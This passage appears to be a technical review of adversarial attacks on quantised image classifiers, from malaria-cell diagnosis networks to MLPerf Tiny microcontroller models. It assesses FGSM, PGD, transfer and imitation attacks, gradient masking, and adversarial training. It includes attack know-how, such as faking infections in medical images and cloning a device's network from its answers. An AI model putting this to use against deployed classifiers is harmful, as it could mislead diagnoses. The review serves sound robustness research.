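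An equivalence test sets the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, such as one percentage point, and checks whether the confidence interval for the difference stays within it. Hasan and colleagues did not run one, but Swin-Tiny would probably pass on ordinary malaria images because the two accuracies are so close.

### From 68% to zero

Hasan and colleagues expected rounding to break up the gradient and so protect the network, an idea they call the "Quantization Shield". The results under FGSM seemed to confirm this, as the 8-bit Swin-Tiny kept 68% accuracy and the float32 version only 15%, though their text does not state the perturbation size. They then ran 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03, just under eight brightness steps out of 255. Accuracy fell to 0.00% for the 8-bit Swin-Tiny, and also for ViT-Tiny and MobileNetV3.

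Random guessing between two classes gives 50% accuracy. A network with 0% accuracy still separates infected from uninfected cells perfectly, but gives every cell the wrong label. The attack therefore inverted at least every diagnosis that had been correct. The researchers' algorithm skips pictures that the float32 network already got wrong.

An attacker could use this to hide an infection or to fake one. Hiding one is probably harder, because a diagnosis draws on many cells and the attacker would have to alter every picture that shows a parasite. Altering a few pictures of healthy cells might be enough to fake an infection.

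### Where the gradients came from

Hasan and colleagues attribute the misleading FGSM result to gradient masking. They say the rounding function's zero slopes sent FGSM's single step in the wrong direction, while PGD worked around this problem by taking many steps.

The study's algorithm does not fit this explanation. It computes the gradients for FGSM and PGD on the float32 network, then tests both versions on the same altered images. PyTorch supports only the forward pass for quantised operations, which left little alternative. The gradients never went through any rounding, so rounding cannot have masked them. The attack on the 8-bit network is therefore a transfer attack from the float32 network, although the study calls it a white-box attack.

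On this reading, the FGSM gap means that many perturbations designed for the float32 network did not work on the 8-bit one. But a gap of 53 percentage points is surprisingly large for two networks whose internal features had a cosine similarity of 0.987. One possible cause is that the attack produced a few extreme activations. Dynamic quantisation sets the rounding step from the smallest and largest values, so a few extreme ones would make the rounding coarser for all the rest. Yet ViT-Tiny went through the same conversion and showed no gap, with both versions falling to about 61% under FGSM at ε = 0.1. The gap remains unexplained, and a programming error is possible. The researchers have published their code, so others can check.

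ViT-Tiny also shows that masking is not needed to explain why PGD succeeded where FGSM failed. It kept about 61% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1 but none under PGD at less than a third of that ε. Rounding did not change its FGSM result, so FGSM was probably too weak an attack.

These problems don't invalidate the 0% result. The transfer attack succeeded on every picture, so a direct attack could not lower accuracy further. An attacker who has the float32 network therefore doesn't need the 8-bit file.

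Attacks generated using an unrelated network did much less damage. The researchers ran PGD on MobileNetV3 and tested Swin-Tiny on the altered images. Even at ε = 0.1, about 25 brightness steps, the float32 version of Swin-Tiny kept 82% accuracy and the 8-bit version 81%. The two versions did almost equally well, so the protection must have come from the difference between the networks rather than from rounding.

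Hasan and colleagues call this a "strong natural defense", but they tried only one stand-in model, MobileNetV3, whose design is very different from the target's. An attacker could train another Swin-Tiny on the same public malaria images. That would probably work much better, judging by Bortsova and colleagues' results with matching pre-trained networks.

The paper describes its transfer attack in two ways, which also leaves some doubt about what the researchers ran. The algorithm starts from pictures already optimised against the target, Swin-Tiny, and adds a single step based on MobileNetV3's gradient. The text describes PGD on MobileNetV3 alone, which is more plausible because the algorithm's starting pictures would probably have fooled Swin-Tiny already.

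### Accuracy now or protection later

Hasan and colleagues did not train a defended network, but they describe a dilemma for anyone who might. A defence could lower accuracy on ordinary smears from the measured 98% to a hypothetical 92%. Patients would then die of missed infections so that the device could withstand an attack that may never come.

A loss of six points, if real, would be serious. In a clinic that tests 1,000 people, 100 of whom have malaria, a device that is 98% accurate for both infected and healthy people would miss 2 infections and raise 18 false alarms. At 92% accuracy, it would miss 8 and raise 72, and the share of positive results that are wrong would rise from 16% to 44%. A real device would combine many cells per patient, so these numbers only illustrate the scale. The threat may also be smaller here, because the insurance fraud that Finlayson and colleagues feared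 is a less obvious motive in a village clinic.

How common would attacks have to be before the defence paid off? Suppose that an attacker alters a share p of all pictures, and that the undefended network gets every altered picture wrong. If the defence costs c points of ordinary accuracy and keeps r% accuracy under attack, the defended network makes fewer errors overall when

p > c / (c + r)

With c = 6 and r = 60, the defence reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than 9% of all pictures. With c = 1, the threshold falls to 1.6%. If the only aim is to minimise errors, a six-point loss is too large to justify protection against a rare attack.

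The argument for protecting the classifier is that an attacker can choose whose result to change, whereas ordinary errors are spread across patients. In a drug trial, for example, an attacker could hide only the infections that remained after treatment.

Training on adversarial examples can also help when there is no attacker. Mouton and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on clean tissue images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it on degraded ones from 24.89% to 45.78%. The robust network would therefore be more accurate overall if more than about 37% of the images were that badly degraded. These results may overstate the benefit of adversarial training, because the researchers did not try training an ordinary network on degraded images, which would take less computation.

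Other medical studies report a much smaller loss from adversarial training. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, it lowered the AUC for classifying kidney cancer from 0.960 to only 0.954, and on a second task from 0.782 to 0.754. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) found no significant loss on chest X-rays when they trained on 191,027 images and used separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial ones. These layers rescale the activations, and separating them keeps adversarial images from distorting the scaling for clean ones. The AUC was lower for most diseases when they used a tenth of the X-rays, which is still not far below the size of the malaria collection. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*,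 Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) also report high accuracy on clean images after combining adversarial training with changes in contrast.

But these networks were trained to resist much weaker attacks than the one that defeated the malaria classifiers. The pathology study trained at ε = 0.0015 and Han and colleagues at 0.005, compared with the 0.03 that Hasan and colleagues used. For two of their three image collections, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues chose the budget at which an ordinary network's accuracy just began to fall. Mouton and colleagues trained at about 0.016, and their networks lost 2 to 12 points. A loss of six points is therefore plausible for a network trained to resist attacks at 0.03, though it would have to be measured on malaria cells. The loss could be larger for a compact network, which has less capacity.

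Some precautions do not reduce accuracy. Hasan and colleagues recommend cryptographic checks that an image has not been altered. The *MalariaNet* team recommends confirming positive results with a second test, which would also catch faked infections. It would miss infections hidden by an attack, because people who test negative are sent home. A screening programme could look for these by retesting a random sample of people who test negative, which would also reveal infections the classifier had missed without an attack.

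## Two studies of 8-bit networks on microcontrollers

The malaria networks ran on a laptop-class processor and kept some values in floating point. Microcontrollers usually run networks entirely in integers, and two studies of such networks reached opposite conclusions. Costa and Pinto judged 8-bit networks generally more robust than the float32 originals. Huckelberry and colleagues replied that conventional attacks may suit quantised hardware poorly and so create "an artificial impression of enhanced security".

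Costa and Pinto's own measurements largely support that reply. Pictures altered to fool the float32 network usually fooled the 8-bit one too, if the alteration was about one brightness step or more. Huckelberry and colleagues also claim that 8-bit hardware has weaknesses of its own, but their results do not show this.

### The shared test networks

Both studies took networks from MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark that lets chip makers compare speed, energy use and accuracy on the same small tasks. Banbury, Reddi and colleagues (2021), in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark*, describe four tasks, two of which use pictures:

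- **Image classification.** The network sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes. It is a ResNet with three stacks of layers instead of the usual four, and it takes up 96 kilobytes.
- **Person detection.** The network decides whether a 96-by-96 photograph contains a person. It is a narrow version of MobileNet and takes up 325 kilobytes.

The benchmark's stricter division allows post-training quantisation but not retraining, so an int8 entry is a direct conversion of a float32 network that anyone can download. Few commercial products would give an attacker access to the original float32 network.

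Huckelberry and colleagues' claim that the two studies used the same models is doubtful for person detection. Their int8 network for this task was 86.1% accurate before any attack, close to the 86% that Banbury and colleagues report, while Costa and Pinto's was 91.0% accurate. Comparisons between the two studies on this task are therefore rough.

### Costa and Pinto's experiment

Costa and Pinto added a third task, classifying 1,747 pictures of coffee plants into four conditions. They converted each float32 network to int16 and int8, the two integer formats that Google's microcontroller software supports. Conversion lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by at most 0.8 percentage points.

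Costa and Pinto used ten attacks. Six need gradients, so they ran these on the float32 network and transferred the altered pictures to the integer versions. The other four (ZOO, Square Attack, the Boundary Attack and GeoDA) need only the network's outputs, so they could also be run directly on the integer versions. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results. For the Carlini–Wagner and Square attacks, L∞ marks the version that limits the largest change to any value in the picture.

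| Attack | float32 | int16 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| Square-L∞, direct | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Square-L∞, transferred from float32 | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| Boundary Attack, direct | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| DeepFool, transferred | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack, transferred | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner-L∞, transferred | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |

Costa and Pinto set the strength of their attacks in a way that favours the integer networks. They aimed for settings that would push the float32 network's accuracy below chance, then reused them on the int16 and int8 versions. A setting just strong enough to defeat one network will often be slightly too weak for another, even if the second is no more robust on average. They considered strengthening each attack until every version fell to 0% accuracy and then comparing the sizes of the changes, but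 decided this would take too much engineering work.

Even with this advantage, the int8 networks' accuracy under the most damaging attack on each task fell to 5.6% on CIFAR-10, 2.2% on person detection and 1.0% on coffee plants. Counting a picture as safe only if it survived every attack could lower these figures further.

### Why direct attacks struggled at 8 bits

Three of the attacks, ZOO and two versions of Square Attack, use the network's output probabilities. Across three tasks, they give nine comparisons between attacking the int8 network directly and transferring the same attack from the float32 network. The transferred attack did more damage in all nine comparisons at 8 bits, but in only two at 16 bits, both with ZOO.

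The result at 8 bits is a strong sign of gradient masking, most clearly with ZOO. On CIFAR-10, ZOO altered no values in any picture when run on the int8 network, so accuracy stayed at 87.5%, the same as without an attack. But pictures produced by running ZOO on the float32 network cut the int8 network's accuracy to 39.6%. These results fit the share of zeros in Costa and Pinto's estimated gradients, which rose from about 70% at float32 to 73% at int16 and 88% at int8.

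Rounding can hinder Square Attack even though the attack does not estimate a gradient. A fully 8-bit network rounds its output probabilities to 256 levels, so a patch that lowers the correct class's probability from 0.998 to 0.997 may leave the rounded value unchanged. The attack then discards a useful patch. This would explain why Square-L∞ still worked at 16 bits, where the levels are much finer.

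Rounding of the probabilities would also explain why the Boundary Attack succeeded at 8 bits, although it uses less information than Square Attack. The Boundary Attack uses only the final label, which rounding rarely changes.

Costa and Pinto discuss the masking at length, but their conclusion that int8 networks are generally more robust rests partly on results from the direct attacks that masking had weakened.

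### Which altered pictures survive conversion

Transferred attacks avoid the masking because the attacker does not need a useful signal from the int8 network. Accuracy under these attacks still varied widely, from 78.4% with DeepFool to 5.6% with Carlini–Wagner-L∞. Differences in how much each attack changed the input explain much of this spread.

The average change per value is the total change to a picture divided by the number of altered values. In brightness steps out of 255, it was about 0.2 to 0.3 for DeepFool, the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner, and EAD, a Carlini–Wagner variant that also keeps the total change small. These three attacks left the int8 network between 68.7% and 78.4% accurate. AutoAttack changed values by about 0.8 steps on average and Carlini–Wagner-L∞ by about 1.1, and both reduced the network's accuracy to below 10%. JSMA, which concentrates on the most influential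 values, made an average change of about half a step and reduced accuracy to 34.0%.

An int8 network also receives its picture as 8-bit integers. If each integer stands for one brightness level, a change of less than half a level rounds back to the original value before the network runs. A float32 network would get the same protection if the attacker had to save the altered picture in an ordinary 8-bit file, so the protection has little to do with running the network in integers.

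The same problem affects Costa and Pinto's PGD experiment, in which they plotted accuracy against budget. Their appendix lists budgets from 0.0002 to 0.0008, which is at most a fifth of a brightness step if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The float32 network's accuracy fell smoothly over this range, while the int8 network's fell in jumps. Costa and Pinto attribute the jumps to quantisation shift.

Input rounding cannot explain the int16 results, because a 16-bit step is 256 times narrower than an 8-bit step. The int16 network still classified 46.1% of DeepFool's adversarial images correctly, compared with 6.6% for the float32 network. This is probably because DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where small numerical differences between networks can change the prediction.

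### Are 8-bit decision boundaries farther away?

Costa and Pinto explain the greater robustness they see in int8 networks partly by geometry. They argue that lower precision increases the average distance from a picture to the decision boundary, where the network's label changes. For a picture x that the network labels correctly, this distance is

d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖₂ for which the label of x + δ is wrong

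Part of their evidence comes from the Boundary Attack, which fooled the three CIFAR-10 networks about equally often. However, the average L2 change to the images rose from 0.19 for float32 to 0.21 for int16 and 1.38 for int8. On coffee-plant images, it rose from 7.15 for float32 to 25.56 for int8.

An attack may not find the smallest perturbation that works, so the size of the one it finds is only an upper bound on d(x). If rounding makes the search harder, the attack may stop farther from the original picture even though the decision boundary has not moved. Costa and Pinto limited the Boundary Attack to 500 iterations, which is few for a method that can need thousands of queries per picture.

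Their transferred attacks give a much tighter bound. AutoAttack could change each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values by at most 0.004, so its L2 change could not exceed

0.004 × √3072 ≈ 0.22

These pictures cut the int8 network's accuracy from 87.5% to 9.8%. A change of at most 0.22 was therefore enough to make the network misclassify roughly nine in ten of the pictures it had classified correctly. The Boundary Attack's average change was 1.38, about six times as large. The coffee results show the same pattern. AutoAttack cut the int8 network's accuracy to 9.5% with an average L2 change of 2.87, compared with 25.56 for the Boundary Attack.

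This rules out reading the Boundary Attack's sevenfold increase as an increase in distance to the decision boundary, but it does not prove that the distances are equal at both precisions. DeepFool needed an average L2 change of only 0.08 on the float32 network, so the int8 boundary could be somewhat farther away and still lie within 0.22.

Costa and Pinto's other evidence comes from DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary by treating it as flat. Let f(x) be the gap between the score of the correct class and that of a rival. DeepFool moves the picture by

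δ = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

which would bring the gap to exactly zero if f were linear. It repeats this step until the label changes, comparing several rival classes along the way. In Costa and Pinto's settings, it then extends the total change by 0.8% to make sure that the picture has crossed.

Costa and Pinto reason that the int8 network's boundary must be farther away because the same pictures fool it less often, but this could happen without any increase in average distance. DeepFool moved each picture only just past the float32 boundary. If conversion shifted the boundary slightly outwards for some pictures and inwards for others, with no change on average, many of the first group would end up back on the correct side, while the second group would remain misclassified. Accuracy under the transferred attack would then rise to about half its normal level.

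The int16 results fit this explanation on two of the three tasks. On DeepFool's images, the int16 networks were 46.1% accurate for CIFAR-10 and 49.9% for person detection, a little over half their normal accuracy. The explanation does not account for the coffee plant result, which was only 8.0%. The int8 figures are higher than half, at 78.4% and 69.9%, probably because rounding the input also erased much of the change DeepFool had made.

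A fair test would search separately for the smallest change that causes an error in each network, using gradients that work. Bernhard and colleagues came close by running the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner with straight-through gradients. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed was 0.58 for the 32-bit network and 0.60, 0.55 and 0.60 for the 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks. Only the 1-bit network needed a clearly larger change, at 0.78. The pattern was the same on photographs of house numbers.

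These figures are also upper bounds, and Bernhard and colleagues trained each network separately instead of converting a finished one. Still, if rounding weights and activations to 4 bits makes no visible difference to the distance, rounding to 8 bits is unlikely to have a large effect.

Costa and Pinto also cite the geometric model of Gorsline and colleagues as proof that the distance grows. According to its formula, going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights would multiply the distance by 256, but none of Costa and Pinto's measurements come near this. Gorsline and colleagues saw little change in their results beyond 10-bit weights, so the model is a poor explanation for any difference between int16 and float32.

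### A gradient similarity of zero

Costa and Pinto offer a second explanation for poor transfer, called gradient misalignment. If conversion turns the gradient, a perturbation that raises the float32 network's loss may do little to the integer network's loss. To measure this, they converted the integer networks back to floating point and computed the cosine similarity between gradients:

| | CIFAR-10 | Person detection | Coffee plants |
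|---|---|---|---|
| float32 and int16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| float32 and int8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The zeros are hard to reconcile with the attack results. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by approximately g · δ, where g is the gradient of the network under attack. PGD sets δ to follow the float32 gradient. If the int16 gradient were unrelated to it, g · δ would be close to zero and the images PGD produces would barely affect the int16 network. Yet on CIFAR-10, Costa and Pinto found that the float32 and int16 networks' accuracy curves under PGD overlapped at every budget.

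The similarity also does not predict which networks an attack will transfer to. Carlini–Wagner-L∞ left both the int8 person detector and the int8 coffee network with 3.3% accuracy, although the similarity was 0.00 for the person detector and 0.99 for the coffee network.

A measurement error seems more likely than truly unrelated gradients. The copies that Costa and Pinto converted back to floating point may have unintentionally differed from the originals, or the comparison may have included gradients that had vanished. In *AERIAL*, the similarity between 32-bit and int8 gradients was above 0.99.

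Costa and Pinto cite Bernhard and colleagues for the gradient misalignment explanation, but Bernhard and colleagues found near-zero gradient similarities between separately trained networks with at most 4 bits. Costa and Pinto's networks shared one set of trained weights, so there is much less reason to expect their gradients to differ.

### An imitation built from 50,000 answers

Huckelberry and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker than Costa and Pinto's transfer attacker. This attacker has temporary access to the device and a large set of suitable pictures, but doesn't have the float32 original and sees only the final label.

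The attack has two stages. In the first stage, another microcontroller imitates the camera, feeds 50,000 pictures to the device and records its answer to each. The attacker then trains a much larger network, already trained on ImageNet photographs, for ten more passes to give the same answers. This method, called Copycat CNN, doesn't need correct labels because it uses the device's answers instead.

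In the second stage, the attacker runs FGSM or PGD on the imitation at ε = 8/255, which is possible because the imitation is an ordinary floating-point network with usable gradients. The attacker then feeds the altered images to the device. The imitation agreed with the int8 target on about 83% of CIFAR-10 images, which was close enough for many perturbations to fool the target too.

Huckelberry and colleagues tested 1,000 pictures per task and attacked both the int8 and float32 versions of each network:

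| Task | Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | int8 | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | float32 | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Person detection | int8 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Person detection | float32 | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who saw only labels more than halved the int8 network's accuracy. The attack was easier because the attacker had 50,000 pictures from the collection on which the network had trained. A manufacturer's training pictures are often private, so in practice an attacker might have to use pictures of a different kind.

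The paper motivates the attack with physical examples, such as a sticker that hides a car from a parking monitor. The experiments were digital, with a separate perturbation for each picture, so they do not show that such a sticker would work.

Person detection lost only 10 to 13 points. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a network with two classes has a simpler boundary, so a perturbation must push an image farther to cross it. Costa and Pinto's results count against this. With about an eighth of the budget, AutoAttack cut the accuracy of their int8 person detector to 2.2% when the attacker had the float32 original. The two detectors may differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

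A poor imitation is the more likely cause. The imitations of the person detector were about 70% to 72% accurate, compared with about 86% for the target. Huckelberry and colleagues point out that their 50,000 queries covered only half as many pictures as the target's training set, and that a yes-or-no answer gives less information than a choice among ten classes. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit and a ten-class answer at most 3.3 bits, so the same number of queries can reveal over three times as much about the CIFAR-10 network.

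They also call their method the only effective one against this person detector when the device outputs only labels, because the Boundary Attack and GeoDA had failed completely in Costa and Pinto's tests. But those two attacks also failed on the float32 detector, leaving its accuracy at 91.3%, while AutoAttack cut the same network's accuracy to 1.3%. The two attacks therefore probably failed because of their design or settings rather than because the network was robust.

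### Is the weakness specific to 8-bit hardware?

Huckelberry and colleagues claim to have proved that their attack is "hardware-specific", meaning that it exploits weaknesses peculiar to quantised networks. They compare their results with those of Costa and Pinto's direct attacks. On the int8 CIFAR-10 network, PGD on the imitation lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, whereas the best attack using output probabilities lowered it by 19.7. On the float32 network, Square-L∞ did better, lowering accuracy by 82.2 points, compared with 44.6 for PGD on the imitation.

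Their own attack had a similar effect on both networks, lowering accuracy by 47.3 points on the int8 network and 44.6 on the float32 network. With 1,000 pictures, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the 2.7-point gap could easily be chance. On person detection, PGD did slightly more damage to the float32 version. Huckelberry and colleagues observe that the perturbations transfer equally well to both.

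An attack that exploited a weakness of 8-bit networks should do clearly more damage to them than to float32 networks. Instead, the rival attacks did worse at 8 bits because masking had disabled them. The comparison therefore shows that Square Attack and ZOO are poor tests of int8 networks, but it gives no reason to think that int8 networks have a flaw that float32 networks lack.

The comparison also gives the two attacks different budgets. Huckelberry and colleagues allowed changes of 0.031 per value, and they list their results beside Square-L∞ results with a change of "0.01". Costa and Pinto's appendix gives that setting as 0.015, so the newer attack had about twice the budget. A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same network at the same limit.

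More importantly, the comparison leaves out Costa and Pinto's transferred attacks. Their AutoAttack and Carlini–Wagner-L∞ attacks had already cut an int8 CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 9.8% and 5.6%, respectively, with smaller changes to the images than Huckelberry and colleagues used. Gradient attacks could therefore already get around the rounding if the attacker had the float32 file, and Huckelberry and colleagues contribute a way to do so without it.

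Huckelberry and colleagues' results are compatible with Costa and Pinto's finding that attacks transfer poorly to integer networks, although Huckelberry and colleagues say they contradict it. The attacks that transferred poorly either changed pixels by less than one brightness step or stopped as soon as they crossed the float32 network's decision boundary. PGD at 8/255 does neither, so a small shift in the boundary rarely undoes the attack.

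### What the attacker needs

Together, the studies establish that converting an ordinary network to int8 does not make it robust. They also show that the success of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker can get hold of. The results for int8 CIFAR-10 networks were:

| What the attacker has | Attack | Change per value | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The float32 original | Carlini–Wagner-L∞ | about 0.01 | 5.6% |
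| The float32 original | AutoAttack | up to 0.004 | 9.8% |
| Labels and many suitable pictures | PGD on an imitation | up to 0.031 | 38.0% |
| Labels only | Boundary Attack | up to 0.08 on average | 6.5% |
| Output probabilities | Square-L∞ | up to 0.015 | 82.3% |

The attacks had different perturbation limits, so the table does not rank them by strength. It does show that the last row would be a misleading measure of robustness. It also suggests that keeping the float32 file secret protects a manufacturer's network more than lowering the precision does. An attacker with that file needed changes of about one brightness step, while an attacker with an imitation of the network made changes of up to eight steps and did less damage.

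It is still unclear whether int8 networks remain slightly more robust than float32 networks. Neither study attacked an int8 network with gradients computed through simulated rounding, which would be the most direct test. Costa and Pinto's best transferred attack left accuracy at 5.6% for int8 and 0.0% for float32, but a perturbation designed for the int8 network might well remove that difference.

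Rounding makes attacks harder in practice for someone who can only query the device. The Boundary Attack still succeeded, but its largest change to any value averaged about 20 brightness steps on the int8 network, compared with about 3 on the float32 one. Slow hardware also delays attacks that need many queries. Huckelberry and colleagues calculated that making 50,000 queries to build an imitation of the CIFAR-10 network would take 0.5 to 3.4 hours, depending on the chip, and that running Square-L∞ on 1,000 pictures would take 9.3 to 67.8 hours.

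The second range is based on Square Attack using all 1,000 of its permitted queries on every picture, although it stops as soon as it succeeds. On that basis, building an imitation takes as many queries as attacking 50 pictures directly, so it would save nothing for someone who wants to alter a single picture. But if a device is sold in large numbers, an attacker can keep using one imitation against every unit that runs the same network, without querying any of them again.

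## Robust training for small quantised networks

A developer can train a network for robustness before converting it to 8 bits, which does not itself make the network robust. The usual method is adversarial training, which attacks the network with altered pictures throughout training and teaches it to classify them correctly.

### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

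minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation around it is the developer's. Training alternates between the two:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run several steps of PGD on each picture.
3. Hold the altered pictures fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.
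4. Take the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the old perturbations suited the old weights.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation would change with the weights. This is sound if PGD has found the true maximum, because the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation. However, PGD only approximates the maximum. If the attack in step 2 is too weak, the network may learn to mask its gradients, which blocks that attack but leaves the network vulnerable to better ones.

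Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each. Training with K steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Costa and Pinto used 10 steps for 50 epochs, which takes about as much computation as 550 epochs of ordinary training.

Robust training happens on the developer's machine. The finished network has the same layers and number of weights as before, so its int8 file is no larger and the network runs no slower. A filter, by contrast, has to process every picture on the device. Costa and Pinto therefore prefer training-based defences for microcontrollers.

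### Robustness at 16 and 8 bits

Developers usually train networks adversarially in float32 and convert them afterwards, so the rounding could reduce the robustness gained in training. Costa and Pinto tested this by training their three small networks with four defences and converting each one to int16 and int8.

Two of the defences were PGD adversarial training, as described above, and Sinkhorn adversarial training, which also penalises the distance between the network's internal representations of original and altered pictures. Ensemble adversarial training adds altered pictures computed on other networks. Defensive distillation uses no altered pictures and trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. The CIFAR-10 results were:

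| Training | No attack, int8 | AutoAttack: float32 | int8 | Carlini–Wagner-L∞: float32 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 7.1% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| Distillation | 82.6% | 65.1% | 65.7% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Ensemble | 85.6% | 5.3% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| PGD | 81.8% | 69.3% | 73.2% | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| Sinkhorn | 81.3% | 67.1% | 72.3% | 3.5% | 19.0% |

Costa and Pinto conclude that a defence that works in float32 also works in the integer versions. They count a defence as working if accuracy under attack stays within 20 percentage points of the undefended network's normal accuracy. The table supports this conclusion, since no defence did worse at int8 than at float32. A result elsewhere in their data seems to contradict it, because the Sinkhorn-trained coffee network was 93.6% accurate under the GeoDA attack in float32 but 6.4% accurate in int16. The figures add up to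 exactly 100%, so one may be the attack's success rate, entered by mistake.

The higher int8 figures do not prove that rounding added robustness, because both attacks in the table were again transfers from the float32 network.

The budgets were also small. Training used ε = 0.008, about two brightness steps, and AutoAttack used half of that on CIFAR-10. Carlini–Wagner-L∞, which has no fixed budget, changed the PGD-trained network's images by an average of 2.8 steps per value, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary network. Adversarial training thus forced the attacker to make larger changes, but did not stop attacks that could exceed the training budget. None of these results covers the standard budget of eight steps.

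Gradient masking probably explains why distillation looks almost as good as adversarial training under AutoAttack. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the final label, cut the distilled float32 network to 4.5% accuracy with an average L2 change of 0.19, the same as for the ordinary network. Against the PGD-trained network, the attack needed a change of 0.81 and left accuracy at 18.5%. Distillation divides the class scores by a "temperature", here 20, during training but not afterwards. The scores are then so far apart that the gradient can vanish. Gupta and Ajanthan found the same problem in networks with 1-bit weights.

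More surprisingly, DeepFool fooled the PGD-trained int8 network more often than the undefended one, leaving 43.4% accuracy instead of 78.4%. Costa and Pinto explain that adversarial training had moved the decision boundary farther from the inputs, so DeepFool needed an average L2 change of 0.42 instead of 0.08. The larger change survived the rounding of the input. Accuracy under a transferred attack can therefore be lower for a network that is more robust.

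Some of the figures come from small samples. The PGD-trained int8 person detector was 78.5% accurate without an attack, 81.4% under AutoAttack and 88.0% under Square-L∞. An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed normal accuracy on the same pictures. The researchers must therefore have attacked an easier subset of the test set. Many of the direct-attack results are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 pictures and a sampling error of around three percentage points.

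### The collapse at 3 bits

Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, came to a much gloomier conclusion, that adversarial training "can not be directly used in quantized models". They rounded only the weights, to 3 bits, without retraining. Their CIFAR-10 network was a wide 32-layer ResNet, far larger than Costa and Pinto's, and they attacked each version directly:

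| Training | Weights | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Full precision | 95.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Ordinary | 3-bit | 47.9% | 11.1% | 13.6% |
| Adversarial | Full precision | 87.3% | 66.8% | 54.2% |
| Adversarial | 3-bit | 19.8% | 17.9% | 15.8% |
| Feedback learning | Full precision | 93.8% | 4.0% | 20.3% |
| Feedback learning | 3-bit | 90.1% | 5.9% | 21.3% |

The adversarially trained network classified only 19.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%. PGD attacks lowered its accuracy by only two more points, so the network had failed generally rather than lost its robustness in particular. On handwritten digits, 3-bit weights reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 98.4% to 42.7%, but the ordinary network's only from 99.2% to 99.0%.

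To explain this, Song and colleagues separate two sources of error in a layer. If rounding changes the weights from W to W + ΔW and an attack changes the input from x to x + Δx, the layer's output changes by

W·Δx + ΔW·x + ΔW·Δx

The first term comes from the attack, the second from rounding, and the third, which is usually small, from both together. Adversarial training makes the network more robust to the first term but does not address the second, which is present even without an attack. The largest singular value of ΔW limits how much error rounding can add for an input of a given length. In the last layer of the adversarially trained network, this value was above 2, higher than in the other two networks.

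Bit width explains most of the disagreement with Costa and Pinto. Rounding error is proportional to the quantisation step, so an error with a singular value of 2 at 3 bits would shrink about 36-fold at 8 bits, to roughly 0.06, too small to matter much. The choice of attack explains less, because the collapse happened without any attack.

The method of rounding matters too. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network also lost 47 points at 3 bits, so this conversion was crude. Li and colleagues converted an adversarially trained ResNet-20 to 4 bits and saw no loss of accuracy under PGD. They also successfully combined adversarial training with quantisation-aware training, whereas Song and colleagues report that the combination did even worse than adversarial training alone. Li and colleagues' claim is better supported, because Song and colleagues left out their figures for lack of space.

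### Two remedies for very low precision

Song and colleagues' first remedy is feedback learning. It measures how far a trained network's decision boundaries lie from the training images, generates new examples where this margin is small, and retrains the network on them. Wider margins should make the network more robust to both quantisation, which shifts the boundaries, and adversarial attacks, which alter the input image.

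Feedback learning worked well against rounding, with accuracy falling only from 93.8% to 90.1%. But PGD attacks reduced the 3-bit network's accuracy to 5.9%, so feedback learning is no substitute for adversarial training.

To resist PGD, the researchers then passed the weights of the last three layers through a fixed curve from telephone engineering:

F(w) = sign(w) · ln(1 + 255·|w|) / ln(256)

Accuracy rose from 5.9% to 86.9% under PGD, but only from 21.3% to 23.1% under Carlini–Wagner. Song and colleagues describe the curve as a gradient-masking method. It turns a weight of 0.01 into 0.23, so it probably inflates the class scores until the gradient vanishes, much as distillation does. Applying it to the ordinary full-precision network without retraining raised accuracy under weak FGSM from 20.9% to 95.3%. Their headline gain of 52.69 points on CIFAR-10 is an average over such attacks, so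 it is weak evidence of real robustness.

The second remedy is more convincing. *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (Song, Ranjan and Li, 2021) gives each layer of an adversarially trained network its own precision. The procedure starts at 1 bit and adds bits until the largest singular value of the rounded weights is at most 10% above that of the original weights and the largest singular value of the rounding error is below a fixed limit.

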